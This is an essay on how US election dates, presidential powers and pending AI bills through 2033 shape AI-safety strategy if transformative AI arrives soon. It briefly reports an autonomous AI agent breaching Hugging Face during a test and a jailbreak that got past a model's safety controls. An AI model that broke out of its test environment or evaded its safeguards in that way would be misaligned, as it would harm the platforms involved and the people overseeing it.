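# How the election calendar bears on AI strategy if transformative AI is near

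## Short AI timelines and the US electoral calendar to 2033

Elections decide who makes US policy on artificial intelligence (AI). Their dates are fixed years ahead, but nobody knows when AI systems will reach a given level of ability. People who expect very capable AI within a few years and want to influence how the US government handles it therefore have to choose whether to focus on current officeholders, the 2028 presidential race, both parties at once, or work that depends little on who wins.

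Suppose that in October 2028 an American company finishes a system that can do the work of its own AI researchers. President Donald Trump has about three months left in office. Voters choose his successor on 7 November, and the new president takes office on 20 January 2029. In those months somebody has to decide whether the company may train a more capable system, how to guard the present one against theft, whether the armed forces may use it, and what to tell China. If the system speeds up the development of its successors, as people who worry about this case expect, the AI that the new president inherits may be much more capable than the one the candidates argued about in the autumn. Advisers who had spent years working with the Trump administration or with the winning campaign could both have some influence, but at different times and over different decisions.

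Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and the balance of power about as much as the industrial revolution did. The system in the example need not be transformative when it first appears; the worry is that it would soon lead to AI that is. AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, and "short" timelines put that moment within one or two US presidential terms. The likelihood of such forecasts coming true is contested. The critical period is the months or years in which people make the decisions about advanced AI that are hardest to reverse. Releasing a model for anyone to download is one such decision, because nobody can recall the copies, whereas a new president can cancel a predecessor's order on the first day in office. The critical period may begin before transformative AI arrives and continue after it, so we cannot tell from a short timeline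 alone which president matters most.

### The dates

Under the Constitution, each Congress ends at noon on 3 January of an odd-numbered year, and each presidential term ends at noon on the 20 January after a presidential election. The Constitution also bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. Trump won in 2016 and 2024, so no sitting president will seek either party's nomination in 2028. Axios' *Everything converges in 2028*, a projection written for company executives in May 2026, describes two wide-open and bitterly contested primaries as nearly certain, with AI among the issues. (In a primary, a party's voters choose their candidate.) This is only a news outlet's judgement, though the Democrats still had no obvious front-runner in August, according to CBS News' *South Carolina to hold first 2028 Democratic presidential primary, DNC vote confirms*.

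No law sets a date for candidates to declare. In earlier open races, Barack Obama declared in February 2007 and Donald Trump in June 2015, which suggests that many candidates will declare in the first half of 2027. The informal contest has already begun. Some potential Democratic candidates had visited early-voting states by August 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democrats’ 2028 presidential calendar set* (2026).

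Both parties have settled the order of their first 2028 presidential nominating contests. The Democratic National Committee (DNC) adopted its calendar on 15 August 2026. South Carolina votes first, on 22 January 2028, followed by Nevada on 1 February, New Hampshire on 8 February, New Mexico on 15 February, Michigan on 22 February and Virginia on 29 February (DNC, 2026). The Republican National Committee chose its order in September: Iowa's caucuses (party-run meetings), New Hampshire's primary, Nevada's caucuses and South Carolina's primary. This order comes from a local radio report, KSCJ's *IOWA GOP CAUCUS OFFICIALLY KEEPS LEADOFF SPOT FOR 2028 PRESIDENTIAL CAMPAIGN* (2026), which gives no dates.

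The opening dates could still move. New Hampshire law requires the state to hold its primary at least seven days before any similar contest, according to KIRO 7's *Democrats select South Carolina to kick off presidential nominating contest in 2028*. If South Carolina keeps its date, New Hampshire would have to vote by 15 January 2028. New Hampshire defied the Democratic calendar in 2024, and the party stripped its primary of official standing. The DNC's chair, Ken Martin, has signalled a harsher penalty next time, CBS News reported. Republicans would take convention delegates away from any state that votes ahead of its turn, but the chairman of Iowa's Republicans told KSCJ that he would have planned to go first even if his state lost delegates.

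| Date | Event | Who holds power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 January 2027 | The 120th Congress begins | Trump, with a Democratic House and Senate |
| Mostly 2027 | Presidential candidates declare | No change |
| 22 January to 29 February 2028 | Six early Democratic primaries; early Republican contests, dates still open | No change |
| March to summer 2028 | Remaining primaries, then the party conventions | No change |
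| 7 November 2028 | Election of the president, the whole House and about a third of the Senate | No change for 57 days |
| 3 January 2029 | The 121st Congress begins | Trump, with the new Congress, for 17 days |
| 20 January 2029 | Inauguration, 74 days after the election | The new president, with the new Congress |
| 5 November 2030 | Midterm elections: the whole House and about a third of the Senate | No change until 3 January 2031 |
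| 2 November 2032 | Next presidential election | No change until January 2033 |
| 20 January 2033 | The next presidential term ends | The winner of the 2032 election |

Turnover in officeholders and party control is uneven. The presidency changes hands all at once, while all 435 House members face voters every two years and senators serve six-year terms. Of the 35 senators who won in November 2026, the two who won special elections in Florida and Ohio have to defend their seats in 2028. The other 33 hold theirs until January 2033, when the next presidential term also ends. A working relationship with a new senator could therefore outlast the Trump administration, while one with a Trump appointee can't be relied on to do so.

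### What a president can do alone

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It takes effect without a vote in Congress, but it must rest on powers granted by the Constitution or an existing statute. The Trump administration has set much of its AI policy through executive orders and similar means. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) lists the Genesis Mission of November 2025 among the administration's acts. It directed the Energy Department to connect the national laboratories' computers and scientific data for AI-assisted research. Some orders change less than their wording suggests. On 29 September 2026, Trump told agencies to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence", but at first the order did not change the definition of AI in federal law.

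Procurement gives the president a second instrument, since the government is a large customer and can refuse to deal with a supplier. The Pentagon designated Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a supply-chain risk after the two clashed over restrictions involving autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Franzen recounts that a federal appeals panel upheld a designation in September 2026 and that Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October. The episode is good evidence that an administration can put heavy pressure on an AI developer without a new law. It also shows that courts can review such a step, though they had not stopped this one.

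Under a 2018 law, the Commerce Department uses export licences to control which advanced chips and chipmaking machines American firms may sell to which countries, and it can change those rules without going back to Congress. Emergency powers are broader and less predictable. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. As commander-in-chief, the president also directs the armed forces, including their use of AI, and has wide control over what the government keeps secret. In the October 2028 case, these are the powers the executive branch could use the same week.

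A president acting alone can also obtain promises from companies quickly, but has no general power to fine a company that breaks them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of large technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, relies on the companies' internal safeguards, outside audits and board oversight. Franzen points out that it rests on corporate commitments and creates no statutory regulator.

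### What needs Congress

Congress must pass a statute to create a regulator with power to punish, or to require every developer of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) to test its systems or report accidents. Preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same matter, also requires a statute. Congress also controls federal spending. The government needs 12 annual spending bills to keep running, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026), and members can attach conditions or unrelated provisions to them. A treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate, although presidents make many lesser agreements with other countries on their own authority.

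A bill has to pass the House and the Senate in the same words before it goes to the president, who has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign it or veto it by sending it back to Congress. Congress can override a veto only if two thirds of those voting in each chamber pass the bill again, which means 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member votes. If the president does nothing, the bill becomes law unless Congress has adjourned, in which case it dies. That exception could matter for a bill that passes in the last days of December 2028.

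In the Senate, most bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to vote to end debate, so a minority of 41 can keep a bill from reaching a final vote. This requirement comes from the Senate's own rules, not the Constitution, and a Senate majority could abolish it. Certain tax and spending bills are exempt under a special budget procedure, and nominations need only a simple majority.

Congress can use some of its powers without 60 Senate votes or the president's signature. The majority party in each chamber runs that chamber's committees, which can hold hearings and subpoena testimony and documents. *A Political Shakeup* (2026), from the law firm Akin, predicts that Democrats will investigate companies' dealings with the administration over AI policy. It adds that they may use oversight to press frontier developers about their safety procedures and about incidents during model training. Such an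 inquiry can reveal facts that a company would rather keep private, but it cannot order the company to stop.

### The Congress that sits in 2027 and 2028

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. They took nine Republican-held Senate seats and will have 56 seats to the Republicans' 44, according to WFTV's *Democrat Mary Peltola wins US Senate race in Alaska* (2026). Hanson (2026) explains in *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip* that the 56 include two independents who caucus with the party. Alaska's was the last Senate race to be decided, and the state certified the result on 23 November with a margin of 12,521 votes, according to Gooding (2026) in *Mary Peltola's Alaska senate election result Is certified*.

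The Democrats had 260 House seats by 3 December 2026, when a recount in Minnesota's 1st district left Jake Johnson ahead by 317 votes out of about 325,000 (ABC News, *Democrat Jake Johnson wins Minnesota US House district following recount*, 2026). Minnesota planned to certify that result on 8 December. Republicans will have at least 173 seats (The Korea Times, *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats*, 2026). The last two seats, both in Louisiana, will be decided on 12 December in run-offs between a Democrat and a Republican (Skinner, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*, 2026). The Democrats will therefore finish with 260 to 262 seats and the Republicans with 173 to 175. The Democrats won 258 seats in 1992 and had not matched that total again before 2026.

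This majority is large, but it cannot legislate by itself. It is four senators short of the 60 it needs to end debate on most bills. Overriding a veto would take eleven Republican senators and 28 to 30 Republican representatives, depending on Louisiana. Just before the election, Trump told an interviewer that he would "become Mr. Veto" if Democrats won, and then that "at some point we'll probably make deals", NPR reported. Any AI law of 2027 or 2028 will therefore almost certainly need his signature and some Republican votes in the Senate. Akin expects much of what does pass to be attached to spending bills and other must-pass legislation. The Senate result also limits the president. To fill a vacant Cabinet post permanently, he would now need the votes of at least six senators outside his party, with the vice president breaking the tie.

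Under these rules, Trump could respond to the October 2028 system on the day he learned of it, by order, contract, export licence or emergency declaration. He would keep those powers until noon on 20 January 2029, whoever had won the election. The Congress that takes its seats in January 2027 could pass a law with him until 3 January 2029, when its unfinished bills lapse. Until the inauguration, the president-elect would have no legal authority and would depend largely on the outgoing administration to learn what the system could do. The new president could then revoke Trump's orders at once, but the Senate would still have to confirm most of the senior officials who would carry out a new policy.

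Several other elections fall in the same years. France elects a president in April 2027, with any run-off two weeks later, and again in spring 2032. The United Kingdom must hold a general election by 15 August 2029. Elections to the European Parliament are due in June 2029.

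## The case for working with whoever holds office until January 2029

In the October 2028 case, every power that the government could use within a week belongs to Trump. The incumbents are the president and his officials until 20 January 2029, and the members of the Congress that sits in 2027 and 2028. The main argument for working with them is that they will make the first decisions if the critical period begins before they leave. Their successors will be unable to reverse some of those decisions, such as letting a developer publish a dangerous model. A plan that only works under a friendlier government does not cover the earliest scenarios, which also leave the least time to recover from a mistake.

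People can accept this case without being confident that transformative AI is close. In January 2025, some advocates of AI safety argued that even a 30% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) within four years could make those years the top priority. By AGI they meant AI that matches or exceeds people in most important domains. They reasoned that the scenarios in which AGI arrives early come first, and that preparing for them often takes little away from preparing for later ones.

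Suppose there is a 30% chance that the critical decisions fall before January 2029, and that influence over incumbents matters only before that date and influence over their successors only after it. An hour spent on incumbents is then the better use of time only if it is more than 2.3 times (70 divided by 30) as likely to change a critical decision made before that date as an hour spent on their successors is to change one made after it. The real threshold is lower, because laws and expertise can outlast an administration, but at 30% the case still depends on incumbents being fairly open to influence.

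### What advocates recommended after the 2024 election

The same advocates thought that many people in AI governance had assumed another Democratic administration, or had planned around one because it seemed more likely to regulate. They now recommended getting to know the Trump administration or joining it, writing proposals that suited Trump's faction or influential members of Congress, and doing more to explain the risks to right-leaning elites. They expected less from work with the European Union and the United Kingdom, from international agreements not designed with Trump in mind, and from a federal version of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on frontier developers. They conceded that safety advocates had few, if any, allies close to the administration.

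Advice from November 2024, just after the election, dealt more with the content of proposals, favoring measures that served both AI safety and the national interest as Republicans saw it. For example, monitoring the chip supply chain would reduce smuggling to China and teach the government how to track computing power. Better security at AI companies would protect American intellectual property and make dangerous models harder to steal. New projects should at least avoid proposals that ran directly against the administration's interests. This advice was based on predictions of deregulation, tighter chip controls, little appetite for treaties devoted to AI safety, and an unpredictable presidency in which one adviser's change of mind could shift policy a long way.

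In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Beall (2025), who had worked at the Pentagon, said he thought the country had perhaps 1,000 days to prepare for AGI, by which he meant a superintelligence that people might be unable to control. Counted from the talk's publication on 31 May 2025, that period ends in late February 2028, during the early primaries. He urged technologists to take government posts with real authority rather than advisory roles, and he wanted classified testing so that officials could see what the companies were building. He also suggested that Trump might be uniquely placed to make an AGI treaty with China.

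Beall didn't explain why, but one reason is that a treaty would need at least eleven Republican votes in the new Senate, and Trump could probably find them more easily than a Democratic successor could.

### Deregulation in 2025, intervention in 2026

The first year largely matched the predictions in the November 2024 advice. Trump revoked President Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office. Republicans in Congress then put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December, Trump issued an order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and barred states with "onerous" ones from part of a federal broadband fund. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally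 burdensome national standard". The administration has also twice renamed the government's AI Safety Institute, which is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026).

On 12 June 2026, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models it had launched earlier that week, for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all users, according to Aydoğan Ağlarcı's *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (2026). Export controls usually restrict physical goods such as chips, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*, but an administration that disliked AI regulation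 had used them to take two commercial models off the market.

Softer measures followed in the autumn. On 25 September, after Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with Beijing, Axios reported. Four days later Trump signed the voluntary White House Accord with the technology companies and, according to the Associated Press, vowed never to "stifle" AI. On 4 October, the week after he met the heads of the largest AI companies, he announced a Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, which is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and the AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*,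 2026).

These acts are less contradictory than they look, because the administration has resisted standing rules for AI developers while acting forcefully in single cases on national security grounds. The November 2024 advice was right that security would dominate, but wrong about chips, which had seemed the surest area of agreement. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers.

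### Companies, incidents and rivals

Companies have the clearest record of changing the administration's mind. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the H200 decision followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had built a close relationship with Trump. When Huang resigned amid a personal and security scandal in November 2026, Trump pressed the board to take him back, and it did 11 days after he left. This is strong evidence that access can work, though few advocates of AI safety have anything comparable to offer a president.

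An incident appears to have set off the Fable directive. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safety controls. But Anthropic said the government did not explain its concern in detail in its letter, and that officials described only one limited technique, and only orally. The company said the flaws this technique exposed were minor and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in describing them that way, and the government's motive is unclear from the letter as the company describes it. The two had also been in dispute since at least March, when the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

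The effect of incidents is easier to trace in Congress. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on model containment to a larger bill because of the breach (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The White House Accord came ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. That timing is consistent with the breach having influenced Trump too, but he had other reasons to act before an election in which AI was unpopular. His order to replace the term "AI" was part of an attempt to repair the technology's image, according to The Straits Times' *Trump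 says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026).

Rivalry with China has led to a dialogue as well as to controls, and it did not stop the H200 decision. In November 2026, nine days after a New York Times investigation of its chip licences, the Commerce Department issued a rule on a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad.

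Decisions that safety advocates themselves brought about are harder to find. The best candidate is the Senate's defeat of the moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn had a deal on it with Senator Ted Cruz that Monday, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*. She abandoned the deal in less than a day, and the moratorium collapsed. Trump issued an order against state laws five months later, so the vote did not change the administration's aim. Although this is an inference from a handful of cases, advocates seem more likely to influence officials who are already looking for something to do after an incident than to persuade them beforehand. For that they need proposals ready and people whom officials trust, which is roughly what the advice of 2024 and 2025 recommended.

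### The AI bills before Congress

Eleven AI bills cleared House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The most important bill for frontier AI is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main requirements are risk-management frameworks, independent audits, continuing assessments and reports of serious incidents, and they increase with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

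The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This power covers the model's development and its use inside the company. In the October 2028 case, Trump's commerce secretary would still hold this power, and it might matter more than all the audits because the company has only just finished its system and may not mean to sell it.

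The AI Kill Switch Act is weaker on this point, although it sets penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. It would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown, but only of systems that companies offer to others, and only after an incident outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test of an unreleased model. The act as written might therefore not have covered the event that prompted it.

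Two Democratic proposals are at an earlier stage. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has published a framework of six principles but not yet a bill. It calls for enforceable safety standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports, according to the National Law Review. For example, companies would have to report loss of control over autonomous agents and unsafe recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable ones.

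Trahan's CLAIM Act, a discussion draft, would let people sue a developer when its AI system causes harm by doing something that would be unlawful if a person did it. It would leave state law unchanged. The threat of lawsuits would give developers a financial reason to prevent such harm without waiting for a regulator, but courts usually act after the damage, so lawsuits would be little help against a decision that nobody can reverse.

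Each of these can become law only by one of the routes below. The table assumes that every member votes and that the majority party stays united.

| Route | House | Senate (60 votes to end debate) | President |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing Congress, before 3 January 2027 | The Republican majority suffices | 53 Republicans and 7 Democrats | Trump has to accept it |
| 2027 or 2028, without a veto | The Democratic majority suffices | 56 Democrats and 4 Republicans | Trump has to accept it |
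| 2027 or 2028, over a veto | All 260 to 262 Democrats and 28 to 30 Republicans, depending on Louisiana's two run-offs | 56 Democrats and 11 Republicans | Congress overrides him |

The FRONTIER Act as introduced is the proposal most likely to win Republican votes. It had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by 18 November, and its preemption clause would stop states from putting "new substantive obligations" on developers over risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Cantwell's framework and the CLAIM Act offer Republicans no such concession. At least one Republican senator does support some form of AI liability. Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents. However, Trahan's draft is much broader, and Hawley's support for his own bill doesn't commit him to supporting hers.

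### Two forecasts for 2027

The day after the election, Hashim (2026) predicted in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act would pass in the first few months of 2027. He expected it to require testing and government approval of the most powerful models and to preempt less state law. The Democrats, with 56 senators, needed only four Republicans, and he thought the scale of the defeat would embolden some Republicans to oppose Trump. He also expected the companies to soften their resistance, because they did not want to upset Congress and were preparing for a Democratic president. Hashim reasoned that Trump, who hates losing, might replace the advisers who had led him into this defeat and then sign a law that had been unthinkable a year before.

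The National Law Review was more cautious and expected many proposals to fail before the 2028 election cycle. It cited the veto, the 60-vote rule, disagreement among Democrats and the approaching presidential race. It considered bipartisan measures, such as children's online safety and controls on chip exports, most likely to pass, and thought a comprehensive law might require a major AI incident. But it said a poor Republican result could make the administration reconsider. In an October survey, 66% of registered voters wanted more AI regulation.

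The disagreement is mainly about Trump and four unnamed Republican senators. Neither forecast has been tested, but events since the election favour the second. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would preempt only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. The new version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. It is closer to what Hashim expected a strong law to contain, but it removes much of what Republicans stood to gain from the original. Trahan also sits in the House, while the Democrats are short of votes in the Senate.

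Democrats are also far from agreeing with each other. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Senator Mark Warner proposes that NIST lead model testing and verification. Lieu is writing his own testing and audit bill.

Republicans have tried to use the time they have left. *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), an article in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti, reported that Obernolte hoped to pass the summer's AI bill in the House before 3 January. The bill would give a federal AI standards centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Lieu wants his kill switch bill passed in the same weeks, but it was still in committee at the end of November. If either bill misses the January deadline, its sponsors must start again in the new Congress.

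The outgoing Congress has shown it can pass a large, disputed bill. On 1 December the House voted 249 to 176 to send Trump an overhaul of federal permits for energy and infrastructure, which the Senate had passed by 62 to 33. Trump has said he will sign it, according to HPPR's *Energy permitting overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews* (2026). But nearly all Senate Republicans supported that bill, whereas Democrats would have to win over the president and the last few Republicans to pass an AI law of their own.

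Chip controls look more like the permitting bill. Members of both parties want to attach them to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential, and the leaders of both parties in the House have backed the idea. One proposal would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. A new bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus has recruited more than two dozen House members and plans to help write bills and advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions. The record since the election suggests that someone who wants a law by 2028 would do best to pursue narrow measures that Republicans already support, and to keep a stronger draft ready in case an incident changes how members vote.

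Committee work can start without any of this. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. From January, they can back such requests with subpoenas.

### Objections to working with incumbents

Critics can reply that access to this administration achieves little. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, wrote a bill that would have required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). If a Republican legislator with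 a modest bill could not persuade the White House, a safety group with few allies there may do no better. Anthropic also tested Fable 5 with the US government before releasing it, but the directive came within days.

Defenders of the approach can answer that both examples show an administration that pays attention to AI and acts on it, which is a reason to work with it. Four months after the White House rejected Fiefia's rules as too much, it imposed something far more drastic on Anthropic. Officials who understood jailbreaks better might have chosen a narrower remedy, or might have known that the danger justified a broad one. This is a fair reply, but it supports technical advice and government service more than lobbying for rules. It also depends on officials taking the advice, and there is little evidence so far that they do. The Super Intelligence Force offers a test, since it is supposed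 to hear from public interest groups as well as companies.

A second worry is that association with one administration may reduce influence with the next. For example, Huang's closeness to Trump helped Nvidia win the H200 decision, but Democratic senators now promise to investigate both the administration and Nvidia's leadership, and the company has been looking for Democratic lobbyists and outside lawyers. A safety organization would have no chip sales to defend, but investigators could still subpoena its messages and records of its meetings.

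Those who advocated this approach in January 2025 saw this danger and warned against alienating the left, since Democrats might well return to power. They suggested that some people work with the administration while others pursued longer-term aims. That division of labour protects a movement better than it protects individuals, who are still judged on their own records. Legislators carry less of this risk than appointees do. Moran, for example, introduced the kill switch bill with Lieu and co-chairs the new caucus with two Democrats, so an adviser to Moran is working with an incumbent and with both parties.

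The hardest objection is that people who help incumbents gain more control over AI companies cannot choose how the incumbents will use it. The government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and withdrew its newest models within about four months, during a dispute over military uses of its AI. A president could use an emergency power like the one in the FRONTIER Act to punish a company as well as to prevent a disaster. Its supporters can point out that presidents already have blunter powers, and that a statute requiring a finding of imminent catastrophic risk gives a court more to examine than a letter that explains little. The advocates of January 2025 listed ways to prevent power grabs with advanced AI alongside networking with the administration. Few of the proposals now before Congress deal directly with the danger of such power grabs, and most would give the executive branch more power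 over AI.

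## The case for concentrating on the 2028 presidential race

The powers used to take two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026 will pass to a new president on 20 January 2029. Someone who expects the critical decisions to come after that date, or who has given up on influencing this administration, can try to affect who wins the 2028 election and what the winner believes about AI. Herd (2026) makes this case in *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, which he posted in August on LessWrong, a forum where many people in AI safety discuss their ideas. When people ask him what they can do about the danger that AI will kill everyone, he tells them to elect a president from either party who shares his concern.

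### Why Herd looks to the primaries

Herd cites a June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute in which concern about AI outweighed excitement by three to one, and he expects job losses and further incidents to increase that concern. He therefore predicts that caution about AI will feature in the next presidential campaign. A president who was sincerely worried could then slow development and force AI companies to adopt safety measures without waiting for Congress. He says the most careful forecasts, such as *AI 2040*, put much of the probability of transformative AI in the 2029–2033 presidential term.

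If both nominees sound cautious about AI in the autumn of 2028, voters will struggle to tell which of them means it. Herd concludes that the real choice comes in the primaries, and that advocates have until the end of 2027 to find or persuade candidates.

The timing premise is weaker than it sounds, because "much of the probability" could be well under half, and it concerns when the AI arrives, not when the critical decisions are made. The step from the general election to the primaries is also doubtful, because a candidate can sound cautious as easily in January 2028 as in October. The primaries do offer a wider field and candidates who have not yet settled their positions. The nominees may not converge either. If Republicans chose a candidate who opposed AI regulation and Democrats chose one who wanted to halt data centre construction, the general election would decide a great deal.

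Herd's claim that a president can act without Congress is better supported. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* describes the Defense Production Act, an old emergency law. The parts still in force could help the executive branch regulate AI hardware and the creation and spread of models. Biden's 2023 order on AI used the act to require developers of certain powerful models to report to the government. A president can also influence companies without compelling them. The Brennan Center points out that developers could ignore concerns the government raises after its voluntary tests, but they know that doing so might bring legal and financial backlash.

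Agencies can stretch old powers far in an emergency. In September 2020, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used a public health law to halt many evictions across the country, and the Supreme Court did not end the policy until August 2021. If courts took as long to stop an order on AI, their ruling might come after the critical period.

A president may not want to use such powers. In May 2026 the White House was considering an order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new AI models before release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks had called to argue that the order's 90-day review window would slow American companies in the race with China, R&D World reported. R&D World describes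 the order he later signed as nearly identical to the cancelled one, whereas CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes softer language than in an earlier draft.

This episode supports Herd's case, since a president with firm views on AI safety would have been harder to persuade. But the same sort of people will call the next president too.

Herd also concedes that his plan could concentrate power. He thinks the government will notice what AI can do anyway, which makes it more important to elect someone trustworthy. That answer relies heavily on voters' ability to judge character. He argues that a slowdown need not give China the lead, because the two countries could negotiate a mutual one, and he cites Xi Jinping's call in 2026 to keep AI "always under human control".

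### Richardson's warning about a first attempt

When Herd posted his argument, the first primary was 17 months away. Richardson (2025), in *2028 Should Not Be AI Safety's First Foray Into Politics*, had warned in March 2025 against waiting for the race to start. He liked the idea of a presidential candidate who ran on preventing AI from killing everyone, ideally alongside congressional candidates from both parties, although he doubted it would work. He assumed transformative AI would arrive before 2033, so 2028 might be the last presidential election before it. He mainly argued that the first big test of political support for AI safety should not be the one that has to succeed.

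Richardson compared people in AI safety with people who work in ordinary left-right politics. Political professionals know who their base and swing voters are and which institutions they need on their side. They know how much support to aim for, which messages work, which issues voters trust them on, and which of their own people voters like. They also know how their campaigns tend to fail and what their opponents think about all of this. Richardson thought most people interested in AI safety politics could answer few of these questions about their own cause and would learn the answers only by running campaigns or public lobbying efforts. He called the fight over SB 1047 a good start and suggested the 2026 midterms or elections abroad as the next step.

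The midterms did provide some practice. Super PACs with ties to Anthropic and OpenAI planned to spend nearly $265 million on them, according to Quartz's *Potential Democratic and Republican candidates are beginning to stake out positions*, and AI regulation was an issue in a New York congressional primary. Abdul El-Sayed won a Senate seat in Michigan, a swing state. In his platform, he warned that powerful AI might escape human control and proposed safety testing for frontier models and an independent agency with enforcement powers. His win shows that a candidate can talk about loss of control and still be elected, but not whether the subject gained him any votes, so Richardson's question about which messages work is still open.

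### The same argument in 2024

Advocates made a similar case in 2024. In June, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can, called that year's presidential election much more important than others, partly because there was "arguably a decent chance" that very critical decisions about transformative AI would fall between 2025 and 2028. The contributor also stressed how few votes had decided earlier races, such as the 42,918 across three states that separated Biden from Trump in 2020. In August, a group supporting Kamala Harris argued on the same forum that the next president might well preside over a decisive period for AI, and suggested that readers consider putting other work aside for three months.

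Hammond (2024), in *The EA Case for Trump 2024*, agreed about the timing but backed the other candidate. He saw a "nontrivial chance" that the next president would oversee the most significant technological turning point in human history. He described the Democratic Party as a coalition of interest groups and the Republican Party as the vehicle of an ideological movement. He thought that because the risks of AGI were still mostly theoretical, a party moved by ideas would respond to them better than one that had to satisfy established interests. His example was Operation Warp Speed, the first Trump administration's programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines, which no lobby had asked for. He had also served on an AI policy committee of Project 2025, a conservative plan for the next administration, and reported that its members took AGI and its risks seriously.

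*Three Months In, Evaluating Three Rationalist Cases for Trump* (2025) compares such predictions with the start of Trump's second term. Hammond had argued that AI safety did not divide the parties, citing a poll in which 64% of Republican voters supported Biden's executive order. Trump revoked that order at once, but Hammond did get the focus on competition with China that he wanted. According to the review, the cases for Trump shared the mistake of attributing too much to the party's history and too little to Trump himself. Advocates assessing the 2028 field should therefore study the individual candidates closely.

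The repetition could mean that advocates keep making the same mistake, or that the chance of a critical period stays high over several presidential terms. Suppose each term has a 30% chance of containing the critical decisions if they have not already been made. Advocates would then be right to call each election unusually important, yet there would be a 49% chance (0.7 × 0.7) that two terms in a row passed without those decisions, so a false alarm in 2024 would be weak evidence of another in 2028.

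If forecasters were making a recurring mistake, there would be clearer evidence of it, because they would name dates, see them pass and keep moving them back. The group that supported Harris cited Dario Amodei of Anthropic for human-level AI in two years, Sam Altman of OpenAI for four to five years, and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind for a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. Only Amodei's date has passed, and there is no general agreement that he was right. Slightly more than half of the presidential term that began in January 2025 also remains. The Fable directive makes it look reasonable to have thought in 2024 that the winner might face serious decisions about AI.

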